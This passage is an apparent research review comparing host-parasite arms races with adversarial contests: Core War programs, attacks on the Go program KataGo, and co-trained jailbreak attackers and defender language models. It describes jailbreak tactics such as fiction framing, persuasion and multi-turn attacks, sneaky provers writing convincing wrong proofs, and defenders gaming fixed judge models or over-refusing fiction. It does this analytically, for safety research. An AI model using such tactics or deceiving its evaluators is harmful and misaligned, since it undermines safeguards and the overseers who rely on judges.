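Common, Morley and colleagues (2019), in *CRISPR-Cas immunity leads to a coevolutionary arms race*, followed this exchange in *Streptococcus thermophilus*, a bacterium used to make yogurt. They began 48 populations with one of four doses of phage and moved 1% of each culture to fresh medium every day for up to 30 days. For a detailed time-shift test, they chose eight populations in which the phage had lasted at least nine days, or about 70 bacterial generations. The results show how often phage from each date infected bacteria from each date:

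| | Bacteria, day 1 | Bacteria, day 4 | Bacteria, day 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phage, day 1 | 98% | 17% | 0% |
| Phage, day 4 | 90% | 74% | 1% |
| Phage, day 9 | 85% | 79% | 36% |

The figures fall along every row, so the bacteria were becoming more resistant. Later phage also did better than earlier phage against bacteria from days 4 and 9, so both sides were escalating. But the bacteria escalated faster, and the phage's success against bacteria from the same day fell from 98% to 36%. By day 16 the phage had died out in 44 of the 48 populations.

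At the highest dose, the phage killed the bacteria in 11 of 12 populations and died out with them. The grid covers only the longer contests, because Common and colleagues left out populations that lost their phage early.

CRISPR led to escalation because a bacterium can hold several spacers at once, each with little loss of fitness. Each spacer recognises one stretch of DNA, which makes CRISPR about as specific as the matching-alleles model and might suggest cycling, but several spacers together can protect against a wider range of phage. The number of spacers per bacterium rose during the experiment, and bacteria with more spacers resisted more phage.

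Some of the gain may have come from bacteria replacing spacers rather than adding them, because in some populations the set of spacers changed completely between dates. Day-9 bacteria could therefore resist day-1 phage without having kept their earliest spacers, since almost any new spacer would stop a phage that had not yet mutated at the site the spacer matches.

Extra spacers are much harder for the phage to overcome, because two specific mutations rarely occur together in the same phage. *The Population and Evolutionary Dynamics of Phage and Bacteria with CRISPR–Mediated Immunity* reports that phage could invade populations of the same bacterium that had acquired one spacer, but not those that had acquired two. Differences in spacers between bacteria also protect the population, since a phage that escapes one cell's spacers may fail against its neighbour's. Common and colleagues note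 that *P. aeruginosa* can acquire such varied spacers that its phage cannot coevolve with it.

CRISPR does not always eliminate the phage, which lasted the full 30 days in two of the 48 populations. Earlier work on the same species suggests that some bacteria lose their immunity by mutation, which gives the phage a steady supply of hosts. The two sides can then coexist without either one improving.

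It is also uncertain how widely these results apply. Westra and Levin (2020), in *It is unclear how important CRISPR-Cas systems are for protecting natural populations*, point out that few species readily acquire new spacers in the laboratory. *S. thermophilus* is unusual in relying almost entirely on CRISPR, whereas many other bacteria can alter a receptor instead.

In one set of simulations, Westra and Levin added bacteria with CRISPR to a larger population without it, in the presence of phage. When the CRISPR bacteria made up 0.1% of the population, they became established in only 2 of 200 runs. The bacteria without CRISPR usually produced a mutant with an altered receptor first, and its descendants took over.

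| Condition | System | Outcome | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More nutrients in broth | *P. fluorescens* and phi-2 | Escalation in five of six rich populations and two of six poor ones; cycling in range in three poor ones | Moderate: few populations, but a second experiment also found faster and broader evolution in rich broth |
| Continuous mixing in soil | *P. fluorescens* and phi-2 | Escalation when shaken; cycling of specialisms when undisturbed or stirred daily | Moderate: clear difference, but only three dates, and shaking changed other conditions |
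| More nutrients in soil | *P. fluorescens* and phi-2 | Cycling with or without them | Moderate: clear result, but only three dates |
| Costly or cheap loss of the receptor | *P. aeruginosa* and six phages | Cycling when phage use pili; escalation when they use lipopolysaccharides | Limited: the phages may differ in other ways |
| Rapid switching between rich and poor broth | *P. fluorescens* and phi-2 | Slower escalation and narrower ranges | Moderate: the time mutations need to take over supports the explanation |
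| Two phage genotypes instead of one | *P. fluorescens* and phi-2 | Phage keep improving; bacteria stop | Moderate: 12 populations per treatment, but only 12 days and an untested cause |
| Natural conditions on leaves | Bacteria and phage of horse chestnut trees | Probably cycling or a chase | Limited: one season, with new strains able to arrive |
| Resistance that phage cannot overcome | *E. coli* and several phages | Bacteria win after half a round to one and a half | Strong for these pairs; uncertain for bacteria with less history in the laboratory |
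| Pairs not chosen for coevolving, alone or in a community | Three soil bacteria and their phages | Two phages die out; the third pair coevolves only when alone | Strong for these pairs; too few to give a general rate |
| Inherited CRISPR memory | *S. thermophilus* and phage 2972 | Escalation, then loss of the phage in 44 of 48 populations by day 16 | Strong for this pair; few other species acquire spacers so readily |

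## Contests between evolved programs and between Go systems

Experimenters can choose which past opponents a computer program adapts to. They can't do this with bacteria and phage, though they can change the food supply or the mixing. Two experiments used this control to run contests over many rounds, one between small programs that fight inside a simulated computer and the other between systems that play the board game Go. In both, later versions did better than earlier ones. But when the Go researchers trained new attackers against their finished defender, the new attackers won most of their games unless the defender searched very deeply before each move.

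### Programs bred to beat their predecessors

Core War, which dates from 1984, is a contest between programs called warriors. They share a circular memory of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction, and the simulated computer runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. A process stops when it reaches an instruction called DAT, so some warriors scatter DATs through the memory for the opponent to run into. Others copy themselves to many places, or search for the opponent before striking. Every warrior has to attack and defend at once, like the attacker-defender teams used to distinguish escalation from cycling.

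Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model to breed warriors in a repeating loop:

1. Start with a warrior written by a person.
2. Have the language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write new warriors and modify existing ones.
3. Run each candidate against earlier champions. At every moment, the warriors still running share a fixed number of points, so a candidate scores best by surviving while its opponents crash.
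4. Sort the candidates by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keep the best of each kind.
5. After many modifications, freeze the best warrior as the new champion and begin the next round.

The fourth step keeps unusual warriors that may lead to better ones. The search produced weaker results when it kept only one warrior at a time, especially in later rounds.

The history length, K, is the number of previous champions that a new warrior must face. With K = 1 it faces only the latest, as in plain self-play. With K = 10, the longest history tested, training is closer to fictitious play. The team made 96 runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior. They measured each champion's generality, which is the share of 317 human-written warriors that it beat or tied.

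In a separate experiment, the team bred warriors against each of 294 human-written ones, and a single round produced specialists. On average, an evolved warrior beat or tied only 28% of the human-written set, but 89% of the human-written warriors lost to at least one evolved warrior.

Average generality rose with more rounds at every history length. One champion that the team chose as an example beat 80% of the human-written warriors. The rise at K = 1 is surprising, because training only against the latest opponent is the method most likely to cycle through the same strategies. One possible reason is that each round's search began with copies of all the earlier champions, even when the new warrior had to beat only the latest, so the search could still build on old strategies.

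Kumar and colleagues also counted cycles directly, looking for triplets in which warrior A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Across all runs, there were 77% fewer of these with K = 10 than with K = 1. Game theory predicts this for training against a longer history, although some of the triplets may be accidental. They averaged each battle over 20 random starting positions, so a close match could go either way. If chance decided every result between three equally good warriors, they would form a cycle a quarter of the time.

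### How much of the convergence comes from the method

Over the rounds, the 96 runs grew more alike in behaviour, while differences in their code stayed about the same. Kumar and colleagues described a warrior's behaviour by its scores against each human-written warrior, and its code by a numerical summary of the program text. They compare this convergence in behaviour to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

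Behaviour also changed more slowly as each run went on, but the method causes part of that slowdown. The newest champion is one of two opponents in round 2 but one of ten in round 10, so by then nine-tenths of what the next warrior must beat is the same as before. The task would change less each round even if every champion were as novel as the last. A shorter history limits this effect, and with K = 1 the opponent is new every round.

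Kumar and colleagues consider the convergence between runs largely unexpected, since the runs began with different warriors. The method probably contributed here too, because warriors in different runs face increasingly similar opponents. The starting warrior is the only opponent in round 1 but a tenth of the opposition in round 10, and the same language model produces all the other opponents using the same instructions. Repeating the experiment with a different language model in each run would show how much this matters.

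Nor did the runs reach an end point. The remaining differences in behaviour fit a logarithmic curve,

D(t) = a − b·ln t

where t is the number of rounds, a is the difference at the start and b sets the speed of convergence. Under this curve, D falls by the same amount each time the number of rounds doubles. If each doubling removed a tenth of the original difference, full convergence would take ten doublings, or 1,024 rounds. If each removed a twentieth, it would take 20 doublings, or about a million rounds. In general the number of rounds needed is e^(a/b), which grows exponentially as b gets smaller. A curve fitted to early rounds may not hold for that long, but nothing in the data suggests that the contest was about to settle.

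### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when these experiments took place, uses a neural network to evaluate positions and a search to look ahead. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With a few dozen visits, recent KataGo networks already play better than any human.

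By late 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues had trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The attacker plays ordinary Go badly and loses to amateurs. It lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones until KataGo's own stones form a closed ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo fails to detect the danger until it is too late. A human amateur would capture the small group inside the ring first.

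Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to remove this weakness by iterated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, they trained the defender, which played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary skill. They then trained the attacker against a frozen copy of the new defender. The attacker could query the defender's network for its response to any position, but could not inspect its weights.

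Compute below is in days on one V100 graphics processor. The fourth column gives the deepest search the attacker faced in training.

| Round | Defender's training (GPU-days) | Attacker's training (GPU-days) | Deepest search faced (visits) | The attacker's version of the ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 | Small, secure group inside |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 | Very large group inside |
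| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 | Smaller ring, less regular, nearer the centre |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 | Small group inside, cut off from the edge of the attacker's own territory |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 | As in round 4, with a larger ring |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 | Much as in round 5 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 | Inner group with points that the players can take and retake |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 | Similar, usually with only one such point |
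| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 | Small, diamond-shaped group inside |

After the last round, the team played every attacker against every defender, giving a complete time-shift grid. With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. The final defender lost only a few percent of its games to those attackers. The attackers generally beat the defenders from earlier rounds. Both sides had kept their gains, so by the time-shift test this was escalation.

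The two sides kept their gains for different reasons. The defender's training data still included games from every previous round, so it continued to train against old attacks. Tseng and colleagues had not planned this, but it brought the defender's training closer to fictitious play. The attacker's old games dropped out of its training data within a round, but it could still beat old defenders because its new version of the ring worked on them too.

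The grid also shows that matches against current opponents can make a defence look stronger than it is. The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the defenders they had trained to beat, except when those defenders used very little search. But the ninth attacker beat all of those defenders, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had probably got stuck refining the first approach that partly worked.

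The ninth attacker also beat the final defender in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it and the attackers it descended from took 26% as much computing power as training the defender. No defender trained against this attacker. A tenth round would probably have stopped it, because the defence had always quickly learned to beat the previous attack.

Nine rounds of training made the defender slightly worse at ordinary Go. The original KataGo network beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits, though the defender remained far stronger than any human. The loss came from the training. Resisting attacks doesn't require weaker ordinary play, since perfect play would also beat every attacker.

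### New attackers against the finished defender

The ninth attacker was developed alongside successive versions of the defender. To test the defender against attackers from outside this series, Tseng and colleagues trained two more against only the last of its nine versions.

One attacker began from an early version of the original attacker, saved before it had learned to exploit rings. It won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits, which is well above the number needed for superhuman play, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The other attacker began from the complete original and won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Neither started entirely from scratch, but the first is close to what an outsider could do with a published Go network and no knowledge of how its developers had trained it.

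The first of these attackers took 1,401 GPU-days to train, less than 5% of the defender's 28,296. But 21,681 of the defender's GPU-days had gone into the original KataGo network. Hardening that network took the other 6,600 or so, nearly all of them used to train attackers for the defender to practise against. An outsider could therefore undo most of the protection at 512 visits with about a fifth of the compute used to add it.

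Extra search did protect the defender from both new attackers. The original attacker had won 97% of games at 4,096 visits against the unhardened network, so a drop to 4% or 5% is progress, but it may not last. The original attacker made little headway for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly learned a strategy that worked against deep search, and Tseng and colleagues could not rule out a similar jump with more training. The ninth attacker had already won some games against the final defender at high search.

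### Learning the variants without learning the class

Every attacker in the nine rounds exploited a ring, and so did both new ones, including the one that started from a version with no ring strategy. The rings differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside. These differences hardly matter to a person who knows how to defend against one ring, because that person can defend against nearly all of them. The defender learned to handle each version it met but did not learn the general rule that a ring can be captured.

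Tseng and colleagues found the clearest example in a different network, which they had built to test whether KataGo's design caused its weakness. KataGo used a convolutional network, which evaluates the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, so it might have trouble detecting that a large ring of stones is in danger. The team trained a Go system based on a transformer, the design behind large language models, because a transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

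An attacker trained against this system won 78% of games, again with rings, even at 65,536 visits. The team also set up a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black was winning, but the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning. When the researchers swapped one stone so that the ring was no longer closed, it correctly gave White less than 2%. Distance is unlikely to explain the error on such a small board.

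The more likely cause is self-play. A program that plays only against itself rarely produces rings, so it gets little practice with them, and its opponent has the same weakness. With more training, the transformer grew stronger at ordinary Go but more vulnerable to the original attacker.

Adding examples of rings gives a defender only limited protection because rings vary in so many ways. A ring may be large or small, may or may not enclose a safe space of its own, and may surround a group that is secure, doomed or undecided. Ten such features with two options each would allow 1,024 combinations. Learning the general rule would protect a defender against all of them. Learning them one at a time would take far more than nine rounds, and an attacker needs only one combination that still works.

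Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks faster, so that the defender can train against more of them. In their experiment, training the attackers to find new weaknesses took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders to fix known ones. They suspect, but have not shown, that training against enough attacks would eventually teach the defender the general rule. They also suggest a defence that keeps learning while an attacker is probing it, so that the attacker has no fixed target.

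### KataGo since the first attack

KataGo's developer was patching the public program during the same period. From December 2022, a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, began from hand-made positions with rings. Each time, researchers trained another ring attacker against the patched network:

| KataGo network | Time spent training on ring positions | New attacker's wins at 4,096 visits |
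|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% |
| May 2024 | 17 months | 75% |

The attackers had different amounts and kinds of training, so the rise from 47% to 75% does not mean that KataGo was getting weaker. But patching had not removed the vulnerability. The attacker in the last row needed only 293 GPU-days of further training because it started from the attacker of May 2023.

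The patches stopped the attacks they targeted. In February 2024, the developer added positions from two attackers that had beaten the December network. By May, one attacker's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the other's from 91% to zero at 512. The second attacker was the only one in the study with a truly different method. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where an obscure rule against repeating positions then stopped it from taking a stone back. Before the patch, this trick had worked much less well against deep search than rings had.

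Since then, evidence about KataGo's robustness has been thinner. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a Go network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. The network reduced a ring attacker's average success rate from 70% to 24%, but that attacker was built for earlier systems, and one trained against the new network might do better. Against Tseng and colleagues' transformer, for example, the original attacker won only 2.5% of its games at 512 visits, but an attacker trained against that system won 78% at 65,536 visits.

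In 2026, KataGo moved to transformer networks. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports significantly stronger play with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Better play in normal fights is weak evidence of resistance to rings, because earlier networks became stronger without losing that weakness. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was small and trained for only 563 GPU-days, so its failure doesn't prove that the new networks share the problem.

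People still report wins by similar means. Ke Jie, one of the world's best-known Go professionals, said in August 2026 that the top programs can be beaten by "playing dumb", according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). Ke said people first used very weak programs to beat strong ones, then found that a human could copy the method. The player makes messy moves that the program passively follows until its position collapses, and can win even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. This sounds like the ring attack, but Ke did not specify a version of any program, so his account is only anecdotal evidence about the current networks. Researchers would need to train a new attacker against those networks to find out whether they are safe.

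### Unfamiliar opponents and opponents that adapt

Core War champions did better and better against opponents they had never met, which seems more encouraging than the Go result. But those opponents were fixed programs, written without knowledge of the champions and never revised to exploit a particular champion's mistakes.

The Go experiment included a similar test. Tseng and colleagues played the defenders from their own series against an attacker trained against the public KataGo network of December 2023. The defenders and this attacker had never trained against each other. The defenders improved against it over the first four rounds and then levelled off, and the final defender, after nine rounds of training, lost only 5% of its games. This result does not show general resistance, because the same defender lost 81% and 91% of its games at 512 visits to attackers that had trained against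 it.

A rising score against unfamiliar opponents therefore shows that a program does well against a wider range of opponents, but not that its remaining weaknesses are hard to find. An attacker that can practise against a defender searches for those weaknesses, including ones that a general sample of opponents would rarely expose. In Core War, every champion faces this kind of search, because the next round evolves a new warrior to beat it.

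The escalation in Go was real, but it coexisted with a weakness that amateurs can understand. The same could happen with language models, whose developers can store old attacks but must also face new attackers who study the released model. To measure how safe a defence is, developers should therefore report both how many old attacks it stops and how much computing power a new attacker needs to break it.

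## Research-scale training of attacking and defending language models together

Since 2025, several teams have trained attacking and defending language models against each other, mostly on jailbreaks, in which the attacker tries to talk the defender into misbehaving. Unlike in Go, no rules determine who has won, so researchers usually have a third model judge whether an attack succeeded. The trained defenders resist many more attacks than the models they started from. It is harder to tell whether the contests escalated or settled, because different scores for the same run can support opposite conclusions.

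### How the attacker and defender train

A typical exchange has four steps:

1. The attacker receives a plain request, either harmful or harmless, and rewrites it.
2. The defender answers the rewritten request.
3. A judge model labels the answer as harmful or safe, and as a refusal or not.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely in the attacker, the defender or both.

A harmful answer raises the attacker's reward and lowers the defender's by about as much. If this were the only source of reward, the defender could win by refusing everything, so researchers mix in harmless requests and penalise refusals of those. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system called Self-RedTeam. Its attacker rewrites some harmless requests to look suspicious and earns a reward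 if the defender refuses them, so the defender has to consider the content of a request as well as its wording.

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the harmless requests in training matter. Its defender is a filter that labels requests safe or unsafe before they reach a chatbot. The filter let through 80% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A version trained without disguised harmless requests let through 59%, and a version trained without any harmless requests let through 25%.

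The studies differ in which models they train and when. In Self-RedTeam, one model plays both roles and learns from both at every step. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called AdvGRPO, which switches between training separate attacker and defender models every ten steps. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) also alternate between two models in *MAGIC*, because they think opposite goals give a single model conflicting lessons. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker and then the defender in each of three rounds. DARWIN leaves the attacker's language model unchanged and instead expands a list of ways to disguise a request, which the model applies and combines.

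| System | Attacker | Defender | Length of contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | The defender itself, in a second role | 3 to 14 billion parameters | 200 steps |
| AdvGRPO | 7 or 14 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Up to 500 steps |
| MAGIC | A separate model | 7 to 14 billion parameters | Alternating blocks of steps |
| CHASE | 14 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | 3 rounds |
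| DARWIN | A list that grows from 50 to 200 strategies | A filter with 8 billion parameters | 20 rounds |

These experiments use small models and short contests. A Self-RedTeam experiment takes two to four hours on four graphics processors, whereas OpenAI's GPT-Red runs self-play on a large scale.

### What the equilibrium guarantees promise

Liu and colleagues proved that if self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, which scores −1 for the defender, the attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender could average no better than −1 at equilibrium. But the defender could score at least zero by refusing everything. It would therefore gain by switching, which means this could not have been an equilibrium.

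The proof assumes that a refusal never scores below zero, and "safe" means safe according to the judge model. The proof does not show that training will reach an equilibrium, and ordinary self-play may never reach one.

The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, although a language model's answers vary. Suppose a prompt that the attacker doesn't currently use would draw a helpful answer worth +1 half the time and an unsafe one worth −1 the other half. The average is zero, so the attacker may gain nothing by using the prompt, and the contradiction no longer follows.

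Wen and colleagues close this gap with a stricter equilibrium, called subgame perfect, in which the defender gives its best answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Refusing is always possible and always safe, so a best answer is never unsafe. The guarantee is therefore nearly true by definition, and the difficulty is in reaching such an equilibrium. The defender learns only from prompts it sees in training, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models.

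### How much the defenders improve

Three of the studies trained the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, so their results are roughly comparable. In the table below, the first two columns of results come from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests. The last column comes from X-Teaming, an automated attacker that plans a conversation over several turns. Each cell gives the figures before and after training.

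| System | Disguised harmful requests that worked | Disguised harmless requests answered | Multi-turn attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86% → 49% | 99% → 98% | 88% → 80% |
| AdvGRPO, larger attacker | 86% → 21% | 99% → 89% | – |
| MAGIC | 70% → 20% | 99% → 97% | 95% → 85% |

All three methods greatly reduced the success of single disguised requests, but multi-turn attacks still usually worked. This was because none of the defenders had trained against long conversations.

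The "before" figures in the first column of results should match, since they come from the same model on the same test. They differ by 16 points, probably because Liu and colleagues relied mainly on WildGuard as the judge, while Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard. A gap that large before any training makes small differences between methods hard to interpret.

A defender can also learn which failures its judge misses. Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard both to reward the defender and to score most of the tests. With GPT-4o as the judge, MAGIC still reduced the success rates of five outside attack methods, but by less. The success rate of the strongest, AutoDAN-Turbo, fell from 75% to 55%. Liu and colleagues also found improvements with judges not used in training. The gains are therefore real, but they may be smaller than the highest reported figures suggest.

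In AdvGRPO, training against a larger, stronger attacker produced a defender that resisted more attacks but also refused more harmless requests. After training against the smaller attacker, 32% of disguised harmful requests succeeded, compared with 21% after training against the larger one. The share of disguised harmless requests answered fell from 96% to 89%. Each figure comes from one training run, but the 11-point difference in attack success is about twice the usual variation between repeated runs of the full method.

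The evidence is mixed on whether training against an evolving attacker protects a model better than training on a fixed set of attacks. Liu and colleagues found that it did. With the 14-billion-parameter model, 37% of disguised harmful requests succeeded after self-play, compared with 51% after training on fixed attacks. In MAGIC, attacks succeeded less often after training against a frozen attacker (13%) than after full co-training (20%). But the defender trained against the frozen attacker refused more harmless requests and became much worse at following ordinary instructions.

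### Attackers that keep using one trick

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker presented nearly every harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel. It did this because an attacker gets more reward by repeating a framing that works than by looking for another. The researchers tried two ways of keeping the attacker's word choices more random. One had little effect, and the other mainly varied the surface details of the story while lowering attack success by about ten points.

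They measured this narrowing against a fixed defender, and Self-RedTeam suggests that a changing one reduces it. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, presumably because the defender learned to resist whatever was common. This advantage for rare strategies also drives cycling in hosts and parasites, although here it appeared as variety rather than a measured cycle.

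Even so, Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the narrow range of attacks in co-training limited their defenders. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, attack success fell from 19% to 5% with the larger attacker. On jailbreaks written by people, it fell only from 39% to 24%.

Narrow attackers also make it hard to tell when a contest has settled. In AdvGRPO, the rewards of both sides rose and fell, then levelled off after about 500 steps. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose the defender from the start of this plateau because they expected further training only to fit it more closely to the attacker's few strategies. The plateau may mean only that this attacker had stopped finding new strategies, and better attacks may still have existed.

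The training method can itself bring learning to a halt. AdvGRPO, MAGIC and CHASE all use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which a model makes several attempts at the same task and learns from how each compares with the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If all attempts score the same, the model learns nothing from them. When an attacker makes eight independent attempts, each with probability p of success, the chance that all eight succeed or all eight fail is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is under 1% when p is 50%, but 66% when p is 5% and 92% when p is 1%. An attacker that falls far behind therefore learns little about how to catch up.

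Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the attacker alone before training it against the defender, partly because the defender soon dominated when both started untrained. The defender had the advantage because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones, and bacteria have a similar advantage over phage. The researchers also scored the quality of the attacker's prompts, so the attacker could learn even when every attack failed.

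### How one run can look like escalation or settling

Markasserithodi and colleagues published results for each of the three rounds of CHASE, which makes it a good test of how much the choice of measure matters. The attacker started without any examples of jailbreaks. Its reward multiplied two scores, one for getting past the defender and one for whether the answer still served the original request, so it gained nothing by making the request harmless.

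They report the share of attacks that the defender did not refuse, which they call the attack success rate. They also use a score called StrongREJECT:

StrongREJECT = (1 − r)(c + s − 2)/8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and c and s rate from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific the answer is. A refusal scores 0, and a fully convincing and specific answer scores 1. Dividing the average StrongREJECT score by the success rate gives the average quality of the answers from successful attacks.

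| Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHASE attacks not refused | 51% | 62% | 76% |
| Average quality of the answers not refused | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Average StrongREJECT score, CHASE attacks | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Average StrongREJECT score, five outside attack methods | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The attacker was pulling ahead by raw success rate, but StrongREJECT scores showed a large gain for the defender in round 2 and little change after that. On JailbreakBench, one of the two sets of requests, the StrongREJECT score stayed at 0.31 from round 2 to round 3 even though the success rate rose from 55% to 70%, because each successful attack yielded less on average.

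Markasserithodi and colleagues conclude that the attacker could no longer get past the defender while keeping the original intent. That is plausible, but StrongREJECT measures how convincing and specific an answer is. It doesn't directly measure whether the attacker kept that intent. The attacker may have been asking for less, or the defender may have started giving vague answers instead of refusing. Either would raise the success rate and lower the quality of the answers.

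The results against outside attacks show a third pattern, in which the defender kept improving but by less each round. Its score (lower is better) was 0.48 before training and fell by 0.21, 0.11 and 0.05 in successive rounds. If every later gain were half the one before, the score would level off at about 0.07. Markasserithodi and colleagues see the shrinking gains as a sign of convergence, but many curves would fit three rounds of data. The five outside methods also stayed the same, so the results can show that the defender learned to resist a wider range of attacks, but not what a better attacker would do.

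None of these measures can establish escalation, which requires both sides to improve against earlier opponents. The third attacker may have got poorer answers because it was weaker than the first or because it faced a stronger defender. Running it against the original model would help to separate these explanations. If it drew convincing, specific answers from that model, the defender's improvement would be the more likely cause.

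CHASE contains good evidence that defenders specialise. The team separately repeated the defender's first round of training with attacks from PAIR, a method that rewrites a prompt after each refusal. On one set of requests, this reduced PAIR's StrongREJECT score from 0.63 to 0.08, while training on CHASE's attacks reduced it only to 0.45. Against PAP, which uses persuasion, the PAIR-trained defender was no better than the original model, while the CHASE-trained one halved the score. An attacker could exploit this specialisation by switching methods, although a developer could respond by training on both sets of attacks.

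The defender's measured usefulness also depends on the test. After round 1, it refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but it answered only 44% of a set of harmless requests chosen to sound dangerous. It answered just 8% of those set in games or fiction, apparently because it had learned to treat fiction itself as a warning sign. Its score on a general conversation test fell from 7.4 to 5.5 out of 10.

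*ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a platform where separately built attackers and defences compete over the same language model. In one run of thirty rounds, a minimal defence had a perfect defence rate because the model itself refused every attack. Counting only the attacks that the defence stopped gave a rate of zero.

In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent attack a web application while another repaired its code over five rounds. The repairs eventually stopped 90% of attacks without breaking the application. In a comparison system where the agents cooperated, up to 60 percentage points of apparent defensive success came from repairs that disabled the service. Huang and colleagues also cite a rise from five to seven successful exploits as evidence that their attacker improved, but this was a running total, so an attacker of constant ability could have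 produced the same rise.

### Manipulation by argument

A model can also mislead by making a false claim look well supported. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using school mathematics problems. A "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong solutions that looked right, a "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that were easy to check, and a smaller verifier model learned to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. Training ran in rounds, so the verifier faced new deceptions as the provers changed.

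The verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure got better at confirming the helpful prover's work but worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, because the sneaky prover had improved and they had not trained against it. Whether the defence or the attacker seemed to gain therefore depended on whether the verifier or hurried people judged the solutions.

The judge models in the jailbreak studies are in a similar position to those people, because they usually stay fixed while the attacker learns. An attacker could raise its score by finding answers that the judge wrongly labels as harmful, and a defender could raise its score by finding harmful answers that the judge labels as safe. Tests with unfamiliar judges, like those of Liu and colleagues, can reveal either problem. People could also check the answers, although the work on provers shows that they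 can be misled too.

### Testing old versions against new ones

Wen and colleagues tested MAGIC attackers and defenders saved at different stages of training against each other, using 320 harmful requests. The attackers improved early, and the defenders quickly adapted. Later attackers struggled to find more effective attacks, and Wen and colleagues concluded that the contest had reached an equilibrium. This is much better evidence of settling than a flat reward curve, but all the attackers came from the same training run.

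Qi and colleagues ran a similar test on DARWIN, with seven saved attackers and seven saved filters. Each attacker had up to 60 tries per request and succeeded if the filter labelled a disguised harmful request as safe. Later attackers did better against earlier filters, and later filters did better against earlier attackers, which is escalation by the time-shift test. For example, the attacker with 150 strategies succeeded on 84% of requests against the filter from the 50-strategy stage.

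The design made escalation likely on the attacker's side. DARWIN keeps a list of strategies that work, so a later attacker has nearly everything an earlier one had. Cycling can begin when a trained model forgets an old trick, but strategies stored in a list aren't lost this way. Many of the new strategies also came from public sources. When Qi and colleagues cut off this supply, the attacker's success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model tested separately, fell from 78% to 52%. *Pseudomonas* and phi-2, by contrast, escalated for hundreds of generations without new material from outside.

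The filter also improved against types of attack that Qi and colleagues had kept out of training. Its failure rate on these attacks fell from 54% for the earliest version to 26% for the latest, while a filter trained against an unchanging list of 50 strategies failed on 49% of them. But the researchers wrote these test attacks once and did not adapt them to the filter. The final Go defender also did well against an unfamiliar attacker, yet at moderate search it usually lost to attackers that had trained against it.

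Qi and colleagues also tested DARWIN's attacker on three defenders that the MAGIC team had released, none of which had trained against it. With up to 60 tries per request, it succeeded on 100%, 100% and 97% of requests. Allowing so many tries inflates these figures, since an attacker that succeeds on only 2% of independent tries would still succeed on about 70% of requests. But against the 7-billion-parameter defender, the attacker needed fewer than three tries on average, so roughly 36% of all its tries worked. The equilibrium that Wen and colleagues saw between MAGIC's own attackers and defenders did not hold against a different attacker.

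## OpenAI's large-scale self-play between an attack model and its defenders

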